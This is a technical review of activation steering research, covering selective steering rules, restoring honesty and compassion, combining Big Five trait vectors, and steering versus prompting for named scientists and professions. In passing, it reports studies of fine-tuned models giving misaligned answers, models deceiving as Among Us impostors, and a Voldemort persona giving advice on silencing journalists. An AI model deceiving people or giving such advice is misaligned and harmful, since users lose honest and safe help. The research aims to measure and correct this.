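All three rules use one direction at one layer. To find it, the researchers averaged the activations over each answer, using answers with and without the trait, and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to find the boundary that best separates the two groups. The classifier gives a unit vector $\hat{v}$ and a boundary $m$ for the projection $\rho = \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle$. For compassion, the direction was almost the same as the difference between the two groups' averages, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The classifier's main benefit is that it also supplies the boundary.

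The constant rule is ordinary additive steering, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, applied whichever side of the boundary $h$ is on. The vector $v$ points along $\hat{v}$, and its length is the gap between the two groups' average projections.

The target rule changes a token only if $\rho < m$, and moves its projection to a fixed target $s$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v}, \qquad s = \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

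where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of answers that show the trait.

The mirror rule also acts only if $\rho < m$, but its correction grows with the distance from the boundary:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the projection ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Suppose the boundary is 4, the target is 6, and the constant rule adds 4 to every projection. The mirror rule has $\alpha = 1$.

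| Projection before steering | Constant rule | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The selective rules differ most near the boundary of 4. Under the target rule, a projection of 3.9 jumps to 6 while one of 4.1 stays the same. Under the mirror rule, 3.9 moves only to 4.1, but the token furthest below the boundary oddly ends up furthest above it. Activation capping with a floor of 4 would raise both 2 and 3.5 to 4.

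The experiments used much stronger settings than this example. For honesty, the mirror rule used $\alpha = 4$, which would move a projection of 2 to 18 and one of 3.5 to 7.5. The target lay 36 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the target would be 24. That distance is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do. Even so, the selective rules clearly make large changes when they apply.

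### Restoring the trait in single answers

In each honesty scenario, the system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. A user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out the mistake also counted as dishonest. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios to build the honesty direction and 112 others to test it. For compassion, they used 50 emotionally difficult messages for training and 40 for testing. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on the trait and, separately, on coherence.

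| Trait score | Llama: honesty | Llama: compassion | Qwen: honesty | Qwen: compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Bad prompt, constant rule | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Bad prompt, target rule | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Bad prompt, mirror rule | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

Coherence stayed between 87 and 95 in every steered case. All three rules restored most of the lost compassion. The mirror rule was much weaker on honesty, and on Qwen it recovered only 23 of the 63 lost points. Its average of 54 falls in the judge's band for noncommittal avoidance. The researchers tried no setting above $\alpha = 4$ for this rule, so a stronger one might have done better. They also chose the layers and strengths using the same kind of scores they report, so the results in the table may be slightly inflated.

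These results come from steering every token, including the system prompt's. When the researchers steered only the reply's tokens, Llama's honesty score was just 38 with the constant rule and 42 with either selective rule. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the bad instruction before the model starts to answer. An emulated researcher has no bad instruction to weaken, so steering might help it less than it did in these tests.

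### Repeated text over five and ten turns

For the longer tests, one copy of the model played the steered assistant and another played the user. The honesty test had 20 scenarios of five turns. In each, the assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The user asked about one part per turn and pressed harder if the answer was evasive. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns with a user in distress.

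All three rules kept the trait restored until the end. In the honesty test, trait scores and coherence stayed close to those of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. In the compassion test, the constant rule lost coherence over the ten turns, while the two selective rules did not.

The researchers also measured how often the assistant repeated itself by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had appeared in one. Both counts rise as any conversation gets longer, so they are best compared with those of an unsteered model. Llama repeated itself most under the constant rule for both traits and least under the mirror rule, with the target rule in between. In the honesty test, the mirror rule caused hardly any extra repetition.

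Repetition also grew within single replies in the compassion test. Under the constant rule, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the last turn. It rose less under the target rule and stayed level under the mirror rule.

A trait score can easily miss this kind of failure. A reply that tells the user "that sounds really hard" for the tenth time may still score as compassionate, and an emulated researcher who raises the same objection in the same words in every exchange could look stable on a measure of scepticism.

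The projections suggest why the rules differ. Under the constant rule, they stayed far above the normal range on every turn. Under the selective rules, they moved toward those of an unsteered model with a good prompt. Once the conversation contains several compassionate replies, the model probably continues in that manner, so fewer tokens fall below the boundary and a selective rule corrects fewer of them. The constant rule keeps steering with the same strength.

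The choice of direction also affects how fluent the model stays over a long conversation. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B and steered it toward concepts such as islands or criticism of art. With an ordinary difference of averages as the direction, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three, as the model got stuck in loops. They then used a direction without the parts that vary more among other concepts than within the target concept. With constant steering along this direction, the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83%, and 98% of the replies expressed the concept.

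Steering with the cleaner direction even kept the concept in replies better than a system prompt did. With the prompt alone, the share of replies that expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71%, although all of them remained fluent. However, Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings from the first reply, which may have especially disadvantaged a method that already produced many broken replies at the start. They also did not test the target or mirror rule, so it is unclear how much a selective rule would add to a clean direction.

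Another option is to steer only some tokens. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that constant steering could make Llama 3.1 8B's output suddenly collapse into repetition, and that the risk depended on the behaviour and on the direction and strength of the steering. Steering only the early tokens reduced these collapses and kept the effect. That might help with a short answer, but it would not correct a character that slips halfway through a long one.

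### What happens to neutral text

A selective rule should do little damage to performance on ordinary tasks, because it should rarely act during them. Herbster and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using the steering strengths they had chosen for each trait. The figures below are for Llama.

| MMLU accuracy | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
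| Constant rule | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target rule | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror rule | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The target rule lowered the score by 16 points under honesty steering, more than the constant rule did. The researchers attribute this to the many neutral tokens, such as those in answers to exam questions, whose projections are near or below the honesty boundary. The target rule treats these tokens as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. The mirror rule acts on the same tokens but changes those near the boundary only slightly.

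Suppose the boundary is at 4 and a neutral token has a projection of 3.8. Setting the projection to a target of 24 adds 20.2, while the mirror rule with $\alpha = 4$ adds $2 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. Both changes are mistakes because the token was not dishonest, but the first is more than twelve times as large.

Results for Qwen fit this explanation. The target rule lowered Qwen's exam score by only about 0.6 points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering, so the rule does not always do this kind of damage. A more direct test would be to lower the boundary on Llama and see whether the exam score recovers, but the study does not report this test.

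The mirror rule also made the model's answers somewhat worse. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to everyday requests with those of the same model without steering, so 50% means no loss. Under honesty steering, Llama won about 42% of these comparisons with the mirror rule and only about 9% with either of the other two rules. The researchers later tested a third trait, non-toxicity, which they had not used when developing the rules. For that trait, both selective rules stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength, while the constant rule scored 37% at its weakest setting and 6% at the strength needed to restore the trait.

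The trouble on Llama comes from the classifier's training data, which contained only honest and dishonest answers about mistakes. Training set the boundary between those two groups, with no examples to show where an algebra problem or a recipe would fall. The boundary can therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly and still be in the wrong place for most of what the model writes.

The same thing could happen to an emulated researcher. An operator might put the boundary halfway between the default assistant's projections and the researcher's. But much of the researcher's output would be code, algebra and quotations, which may show little of either character. If these fall below the boundary, the target rule would push them toward the researcher's manner.

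The operator should therefore collect a third sample, of the emulated researcher doing ordinary work, and set the boundary so that most of the sample's tokens lie above it. If these neutral tokens fall between 3 and 5, and lapses into the assistant persona fall between 1 and 3.5, a boundary of 3 leaves all the neutral tokens alone but misses the mildest lapses. When the two groups overlap, a correction that grows with a token's distance from the boundary is safer than one that moves tokens to a fixed target, because tokens in the overlap get only a small push.

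*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also supports selective steering, in tests on reducing toxic text from Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. At the same level of toxicity, two existing methods that steer only some tokens generally did less harm than constant steering to the models' ability to predict ordinary text. The paper's new method also selects individual numbers within each activation. It changes a number only if that number reliably differs between toxic and non-toxic text and its current value fits toxic text better. Within the same limit on lost capability, toxic continuations from Gemma fell from 6.52% to 3.52% when one of the existing methods chose the tokens, and to 0.48% when the new method also chose the numbers. Even when a token needs correcting, much of its activation may therefore be better left unchanged. For Qwen, MMLU results differed little between the methods.

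### One trait and the rest of the character

Herbster and colleagues also tested whether steering along an honesty direction repairs more than honesty. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it behave badly on unrelated subjects as well. The fine-tuning lowered its score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model with the honesty direction taken from the original Llama. The target rule raised the score to 79.4% and the mirror rule raised it to 74.6%.

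The rest of the character recovered much less. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. Steering along one direction more than reversed the change in that direction's trait but removed only about half of the wider change. The result is more encouraging for someone who wants to fine-tune a model on a researcher's papers, since a direction from the original model may still work after fine-tuning.

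In another test, the models played Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers attribute this to honesty because they say the rules do no measurable harm to capability. But the target rule had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors' losses under that rule may have come from playing badly, which makes the mirror rule's result easier to trust.

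### From ten turns to days of work

Both models are already honest and compassionate under an ordinary prompt, so steering was returning them to something they do well by default. But an emulated researcher has to stay away from the model's default, possibly in many traits at once. Each test also consisted entirely of talk about one subject, either a failure or the user's distress, while a researcher's day would include reading, coding and arguing.

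The honesty tests used much shorter conversations than the ones in which unsteered characters faded. Replies in the honesty tests had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the assistant would write about 10,000 tokens in a ten-turn conversation if every reply were that long. The longest dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, where the fading occurred, had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens from both speakers combined, depending on the model.

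Days of work can take far more tokens than a conversation. In 2026, Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The agents produced about six billion tokens. If 60 agents had shared this equally, each would have written 100 million, or 10,000 times as many as the assistant in a ten-turn conversation. The project gives only a sense of scale, because the agents were not imitating anyone.

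A hundred million tokens is about a hundred times what Gemini 2.5 Flash can take in at once, so an agent working at that scale has to restart many times from notes. Anthropic reports that its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and that the work succeeded once the agents used a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

A possible advantage of steering here is that the same direction and boundary apply after every restart, even if the notes contain little about the character. But a badly placed boundary would also distort neutral text after every restart. Ten-turn tests cannot show whether such small distortions would build up as the agent continues from its own notes.

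## Combining trait directions into one personality

Steering a badly fine-tuned model toward honesty removed only about half of the wider change in its behaviour, so correcting one trait does not correct the rest of a character. The next step is to steer several traits at once. Most studies that try this use the Big Five, a standard psychological description of personality in terms of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and react strongly to stress). If each trait has its own direction, adding the five directions in the right amounts might produce a particular personality.

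### Arithmetic with traits

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) took this idea furthest. They used Chen and colleagues' procedure to make ten persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of five traits. Extraversion, for example, has an "outgoing" vector and a "solitary" one.

The vectors varied widely in how much they changed the model's scores. Without steering, the model scored 45 out of 100 for being outgoing, and with the outgoing vector it scored 85 at a coefficient of 1 and 98 at 2. The dependability vector had little room to raise the model's score, which was already 94. The "self-interested" vector raised its score only from 8 to 21, even at a coefficient of 2. That vector matters for emulating a critical researcher, because Feng and colleagues define this end of agreeableness to include scepticism and direct speech. On a different benchmark, they got Llama 3 8B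 to score 4.75 out of 5 for the same end of the trait, so the vector's weak effect may depend on the model or the questions.

To test whether the vectors can be added and subtracted, the researchers turned a personality questionnaire into everyday situations and had a judge score the steered model's responses. Adding the compassionate vector to the outgoing one raised both agreeableness and extraversion. Subtracting it instead kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. The next table shows another combination, with each vector at a coefficient of 1.

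| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Each vector worked almost as well in the combination as it did alone. The combination also made the model more careless, which was not the aim, but the 8.4-point increase was predictable from the 0.7 and 7.7 points that the two vectors added separately.

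### What the 91% win rate measures

People are not equally outgoing in every situation, so the framework can also change the mix before each reply. The model first reads the character's description and the latest message, and chooses a coefficient $\alpha_i$ between −2 and 2 for each trait. The software ignores small coefficients, up to 0.5 in either direction, and adds up the rest:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

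It then adds $v$ to the model's activations throughout the reply. In one example, a public defender has to turn down a team lunch because of a court deadline. With a mix of +1 for dependable, −1 for outgoing and −0.5 for compassionate, the steered refusal was firmer than the unsteered one.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 100 invented characters, each of whom goes through eight situations with a planned sequence of emotions. For each situation, GPT-4.1-mini was given the intended emotion and style and compared a steered and an unsteered reply from the same model. Across six models, it chose the steered reply in 73.2% to 90.8% of cases. The paper's abstract gives the top figure as "up to 91%".

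A win therefore means only that the steered reply beat an unsteered one. The judge never compared a reply with anything a real person had written. The scoring also favours a method that makes replies more emotional. In one situation, a food truck owner was supposed to sound overwhelmed, and the unsteered reply lost because it was too composed.

The judge may also have been biased. Its published prompt labels the first reply "Steered" and the second "Non-steered". If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the judge's input identified the steered reply, and any preference for the first position would also have helped the steered model. The researchers compared GPT-4.1-mini with three human experts on 200 replies and found a correlation of 0.91, but the raters scored single replies without knowing how the model had been steered, so this check doesn't validate the comparisons.

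One of the judge's criteria was depth, described in its prompt as insight and quality of reasoning. Depth matters more for an emulated researcher than sounding appropriately overwhelmed, but the win rates for depth were only 48.0% to 61.4%. Qwen3-4B, which had the best overall result, won 49.1% of these comparisons, about the same as chance.

The framework is also better suited to adapting a character than to keeping it stable. It worked best when the model chose the coefficients from the latest message alone, with a win rate of 83.4%, compared with 80.9% when the model was given the whole conversation. The prompt for choosing coefficients is written for a fixed starting point of high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, which fits the default assistant better than it fits many researchers.

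On an outside benchmark, PersonalityBench, the vectors scored 9.60, fine-tuning scored 9.61, and a prompting method scored 9.43. Each figure is the sum of the scores for the two ends of a trait, each out of 5. With all three methods so close to the maximum of 10, there is little room to tell good methods apart. The benchmark also tests one trait at a time, so it provides no evidence about combinations.

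### Good probes and weak levers

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) got less encouraging results from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had it fill in a 50-question Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Hermione Granger and Tony Soprano. This gave every character a score for each trait and a description in the character's own words. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten other questions in line with each description, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait.

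The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, although the regression had not used any adjectives. Steering along them also worked when the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that fit it best. As the steering coefficient rose, the model switched from introverted statements to extraverted ones.

But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. It also had little effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers only read these and did not score them. An emulated researcher would normally have a description in its prompt and write open-ended text, the two conditions in which steering had little or no effect.

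A direction can predict a trait well but be poor for steering, because prediction only requires a correlation with the trait, while steering has to change something that the later layers use. Suppose that extraverted characters have an average activation of $(3, 3)$ and introverted ones $(1, 1)$. The first number determines how talkative the text is, but it also varies a lot from answer to answer for other reasons. The second number hardly varies within each group, and the later layers don't use it. A regression will rely almost entirely on the second number because it predicts the trait more accurately, so its direction will be close to $(0, 1)$, and steering along it will barely change how talkative the text is.

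Adding 2 units of this direction to an introverted activation gives $(1, 3)$. The probe now classifies the activation as extraverted, but the text stays the same. Adding the difference between the two averages, $(2, 2)$, instead gives $(3, 3)$, which changes both the classification and the text.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found the same gap between reading a trait and steering it in tests on 14 models. They trained probes on activations recorded as a model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. The probes classified new examples perfectly, but in open-ended tests they gave the strongest steering in only 0.5% to 2.1% of comparisons. A difference of average activations, recorded as the model itself said statements such as "I like to see the best in others," gave the strongest steering in 89.5%.

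The choice of text seems to explain more of this result than the choice between regression and averages. When Blas and colleagues took a difference of averages from the yes-or-no answers, it won 1.2% of comparisons. Still, *The Steerable Self*, a study of small Llama models, also found that adding activation vectors raised and lowered Big Five traits, while steering with probes was unreliable.

With their best vectors, Blas and colleagues also changed open-ended answers much more than Frising and Balcells did. Steering beat a strong personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that Blas and colleagues steered every token of the reply, and the effect weakened when they skipped tokens. Frising and Balcells changed only the last token of the prompt, so their steering may have been too weak to show in longer text.

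The conflict with the prompt may also matter less for an emulation, because the description of an emulated researcher would support the steering. In 13 of the 14 models, steering and prompting toward the same trait worked better together than either did alone. An extravert's description, by contrast, works against steering toward introversion and leaves little room for steering toward more extraversion. However, the replies in this study were at most 64 tokens long, and the study did not combine vectors for different traits.

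### Do the traits interfere?

Trait vectors are simplest to add when they are close to perpendicular. Feng and colleagues describe theirs as approximately perpendicular, but some overlap heavily. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and the outgoing and careless vectors have one of 0.64. They attribute the overlap to stereotypes in the training text.

When trait directions overlap, adding them changes how strongly each one is applied. In one set of tones, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.46 between casual and empathetic and −0.45 between concise and expert. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding both to an activation raises its projection on each by $1 + c$. The increase is therefore 1.46 for the first pair but only 0.55 for the second. Raising both coefficients to $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ would bring the second pair's increase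 up to 1, but the combined vector would then be about 35% longer than the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, and strong steering tends to damage the text. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if two traits are negatively correlated and the first vector's coefficient is fixed, no coefficient for the second vector can express both traits well.

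Combining trait vectors often weakens the traits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of applying two vectors at once, and all of them reduced trait expression by at least 15%. In many cases, one trait dominated the other.

Steering at one layer can also spoil the vectors for later layers, because those vectors come from an unsteered model. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training each new direction partly on activations already steered along the earlier ones. With this correction, Llama 3 8B reached a profile of high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism. Without it, the model's text became incoherent before the traits had moved much. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence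 about whole conversations.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) give the strongest evidence against treating traits as independent in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*. They steered two 8B models up and down along each Big Five trait and had a judge score all five traits from 1 to 5. When they steered Llama up on openness rather than down, its openness score was 3.1 points higher, but its neuroticism score was 3.5 points lower. After they made the five directions exactly perpendicular, the differences were still 2.9 and −3.0. This change also reduced fluency, from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering openness up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering it down. An earlier study from the same group, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), found that making the directions perpendicular weakened steering considerably.

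Perpendicular directions can interfere because the effect on the text depends on how the later layers respond. For a small push $\alpha$ along $v_i$, the score for trait $j$ changes by roughly

$$\alpha \langle g_j, v_i \rangle$$

where $g_j$ shows how that score responds to small changes in the activation. Making $v_i$ perpendicular to $v_j$ does not make it perpendicular to $g_j$. With $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $g_2 = (0.5, 1)$, a push of 2 along $v_1$ raises the second trait by 1.

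The same problem limits a mathematical guarantee in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). The method can set several coordinates of an activation independently and in any order, but the behaviours they control may still affect each other. Low overlap between vectors does seem to help. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), nearly perpendicular vectors for language and jailbreaking combined well, while the vectors for language and conciseness, which overlapped more, combined less consistently.

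Both sides of the dispute probably overstate their case. To show that the vectors act independently, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector fixed while varying the compassionate one. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points out of 100. But they ran this test on only one pair of traits, and the model was already so compassionate that even agreeableness rose by no more than 7.4 points.

The averages that Bhandari and colleagues report are consistent with only eight to ten answers per trait. The judge also appears to have scored all five traits on the same answers, and a cheerful answer can easily seem open, agreeable and calm at once. Blas and colleagues found that steering affected the target trait most but tended to shift other traits too. The average strength of the correlation was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Someone who makes an emulated researcher more open to new ideas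 should therefore check whether it also worries less about errors.

### Extracting a combination directly

If sums of trait vectors are unreliable, one can instead extract a single direction for the combination. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, did this with eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. They generated self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on all eight tendencies. For a single tendency, the direction was the difference in average activations between the ten highest-scoring characters and the ten lowest. For a pair, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and took the same difference between the top and bottom ten.

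They then found the weighted sum of the two single directions closest to the joint direction and measured the length of the remainder. A remainder of 0 would be a perfect match. Because the joint direction had length 1, a random vector would leave a remainder of about 1. The figures are averages over twelve pairs.

| Length of leftover | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the pair's own directions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
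| Using unrelated directions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

A leftover of 0.38 means that the best sum points only about 22 degrees away from the joint direction. The worst pair left 0.60 to 0.68, or around 40 degrees. Some of this difference may be noise, since each direction comes from just 20 characters, and the study's comparisons do not show how much two estimates of the same direction would differ. Some of the agreement may also be built in, because a character with a very high score for one tendency is likely to rank high on the sum.

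Zai and colleagues did not test whether the best sum steers a model as well as the joint direction does. They showed that one joint direction could change both scores in Llama, but those scores came from the steered model's questionnaire answers, which may not match its behaviour. They also acknowledge that Jung's scheme has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five. Even so, the parts of the joint directions that the sums left out suggest that a sum can miss part of a combination of just two tendencies. For a particular researcher, extracting one direction from the person's own material may be better than building it from five traits.

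### How many researchers share a profile

Even if trait directions combined perfectly, they would describe a type of person rather than a specific individual. If steering could set each of the Big Five traits to any of five levels, there would be $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible profiles. If a million researchers were spread evenly among them, about 320 would share each profile, and a model steered to that profile would match all 320 equally well.

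An even spread underestimates how many researchers share a profile, because most people are near the middle on most traits. If the five levels of each trait contained 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of researchers, and the traits were independent, the middle profile would contain $0.4^5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10{,}240$ people. A randomly chosen researcher would share a profile with nearly 1,200 others on average. That average would be higher in practice, because real traits are correlated and people who choose research are probably more alike than the general population.

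Finer levels would reduce the crowding, but steering is not precise enough for them. Twenty levels per trait would allow 3.2 million profiles, enough to give every researcher a different one. Each level would be 5 points wide on a 100-point scale, and when Feng and colleagues steered toward nervousness at a coefficient of 2, carelessness rose by 15 points, or three levels.

A precise score would still leave out much of the trait it measures. Frising and Balcells used a questionnaire with ten questions per trait and five possible answers to each. There are 856,945 ways to answer ten questions like these and average exactly 3. The two researchers mention the "persome", a hypothetical counterpart to the genome, to make the point that people with similar traits can answer individual questions very differently.

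The Big Five also leave out most of what makes one researcher's work different from another's. Two researchers with identical scores may have read different papers, trust different methods and disagree about whether a proof strategy can work. One may have spent a year on that strategy and know where it fails. Adjusting openness or conscientiousness cannot give a model that knowledge, however many levels the scale has.

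## Vectors against prompts for named scientists and described professions

A prompt can name the person the model should imitate, such as Marie Curie, and the model can then draw on whatever it learned in training about her life and field. No set of trait scores would supply that knowledge. An operator might hope that a vector for Curie would have the same effect as the prompt and keep working when the prompt loses influence. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours, including impersonations of Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking.

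### Fifty behaviours

GPT-4.1 scored each answer out of 100 for how well it showed the intended behaviour. These are the average scores for four of the five kinds of behaviour, with the same Llama model in both columns.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a doctor or a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
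| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on traits but fell 38 points behind on public figures. Curie and the doctor were among the worst cases, at 40 to 60 points below prompting. Steering had mixed results on the fifth kind, style and format. It could produce double spacing, for example, but often failed to write in capital letters.

Stronger steering does not solve the problem. As the steering coefficient rose, the model expressed the behaviour more up to a point and then less, probably because the text had begun to break down. Ten examples were enough to find the direction, but vectors made from 100 or more could be applied more strongly.

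Steered answers were also less relevant and less coherent than prompted ones. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the user's question, while prompted answers averaged 78.6 from Llama and 82.4 from GPT-4.1. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A model steered to play Einstein might therefore sound like a physicist but fail to answer the user's question.

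### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. An anxious disposition can affect every sentence, so a constant push in one direction can express it. An impersonation of Curie needs particular facts, such as her discovery of radium, at the right moments. They argue that steering can change the style of an answer but cannot supply the knowledge that a specific identity requires.

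The explanation needs some refinement, because Llama already has many of these facts in its weights. The same model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. A vector for Curie would only have to make the model recall what it had learned. Vectors may be able to do some of this. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025) added vectors for professions to several models and found that they could improve performance on tasks in the matching field, with more robust effects in larger models. But better performance across a field is much less specific than recalling one person's life and opinions.

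Bas and Novak also steered only the fifteenth layer, and the steering method greatly affects the results. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested several methods on the same Llama model with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as prompted text, then compared the trait scores.

| Method | Trait score at equal coherence |
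|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 30.2 |
| Learned steering, one layer | 74.7 |
| Learned steering, all layers | 96.4 |
| Prompting | 95.7 |

To develop the learned method, Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas additive steering pushes them all equally. They therefore trained a rule that sets a separate strength for each token:

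$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\ \langle w, h \rangle + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and training sets $w$, $b$ and $z$. If $\langle w, h \rangle + b$ is $-1$ for one token and 2 for the next, the rule adds nothing to the first and $2\alpha z$ to the second. Unlike activation capping, the learned rule is meant to reproduce the uneven pattern that the prompt would have created.

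These results weaken the contrast between traits and people. At equal coherence, ordinary steering at one layer did far worse than prompting on traits too. Bas and Novak set no coherence requirement for their trait scores. A judge can recognise anxiety in rambling text, but an account of how Curie isolated radium has to make sense. Some of the gap between traits and public figures may therefore exist because steering makes the text less coherent, which obscures knowledge more than mood.

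The learned method might do better on Curie, but Heyman and Vandeputte did not test named people. Another of their experiments, in which they steered models to follow formatting instructions, suggests a limit. Some instructions included a number, such as a request for two or three sections. A single direction can represent "has sections", but there is no obvious way for it to represent how many. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of instructions with the best steering and no prompt, compared with 85.7% with prompting, although steering did slightly better than prompting on two other models. The details that distinguish Einstein from Hawking would be similarly hard to represent with a direction for "physicist".

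Another weakness is the judge, GPT-4.1, which Bas and Novak acknowledge may reward exaggerated impressions over realistic ones. Even a judge that scored impersonation fairly might not detect whether the character thinks like the person. Gu and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced a person's thinking.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues show in *personascope* that a model's answer about its identity can be a misleading guide to its behavior. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort in four ways, including a two-sentence system prompt and fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but their answers to a question about silencing journalists ranged from a refusal to detailed advice. Llama 3.3 70B took on the prompted Voldemort almost completely, scoring 0.96 out of 1 for depth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. The strength of prompting therefore varies between models,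 and a steering vector might compare better where prompting works badly.

That study used Curie as its harmless comparison, and models could adopt her persona deeply with almost no change in values. But the measure mainly tracked harmful behaviour, so it could not show whether "Curie" judged scientific evidence differently from the assistant.

### Six occupations

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, made a more controlled comparison for professions. They chose six occupations, some very similar, such as a lawyer who handles company mergers and a professor of corporate law. Each role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other five fields. Like Kelkar and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the default assistant's activations from the role's to get each role's vector. They gave both groups of questions equal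 weight so that the vector would represent more than the subject matter.

The vectors distinguished even similar roles. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lawyer and law professor vectors were 49 to 53 degrees apart, depending on the layer, while vectors from repeated runs for the same role nearly coincided. This is encouraging for distinguishing two researchers in the same field. The vectors for all six roles also shared a large component. With that component removed, the remainder still produced most of the steering effect, so the effect does not come only from moving away from the assistant.

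An answer counted as a success if a language model judged it fully in role and coherent.

| Successful answers on Qwen | All questions | Role's own field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 34.6% | 80.0% | 25.6% |
| Vector alone | 32.0% | 55.6% | 27.3% |

Without a prompt or vector, the success rate was 9.3% overall, and a random vector of the same size made no clear difference. The vector worked about as well as the prompt on questions from other fields, but was 24 points behind in the role's own field. This fits Bas and Novak's explanation, since expertise matters most there. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they did not test. The prompt explained how someone in the role would reason about the field, while the vector was used without such instructions.

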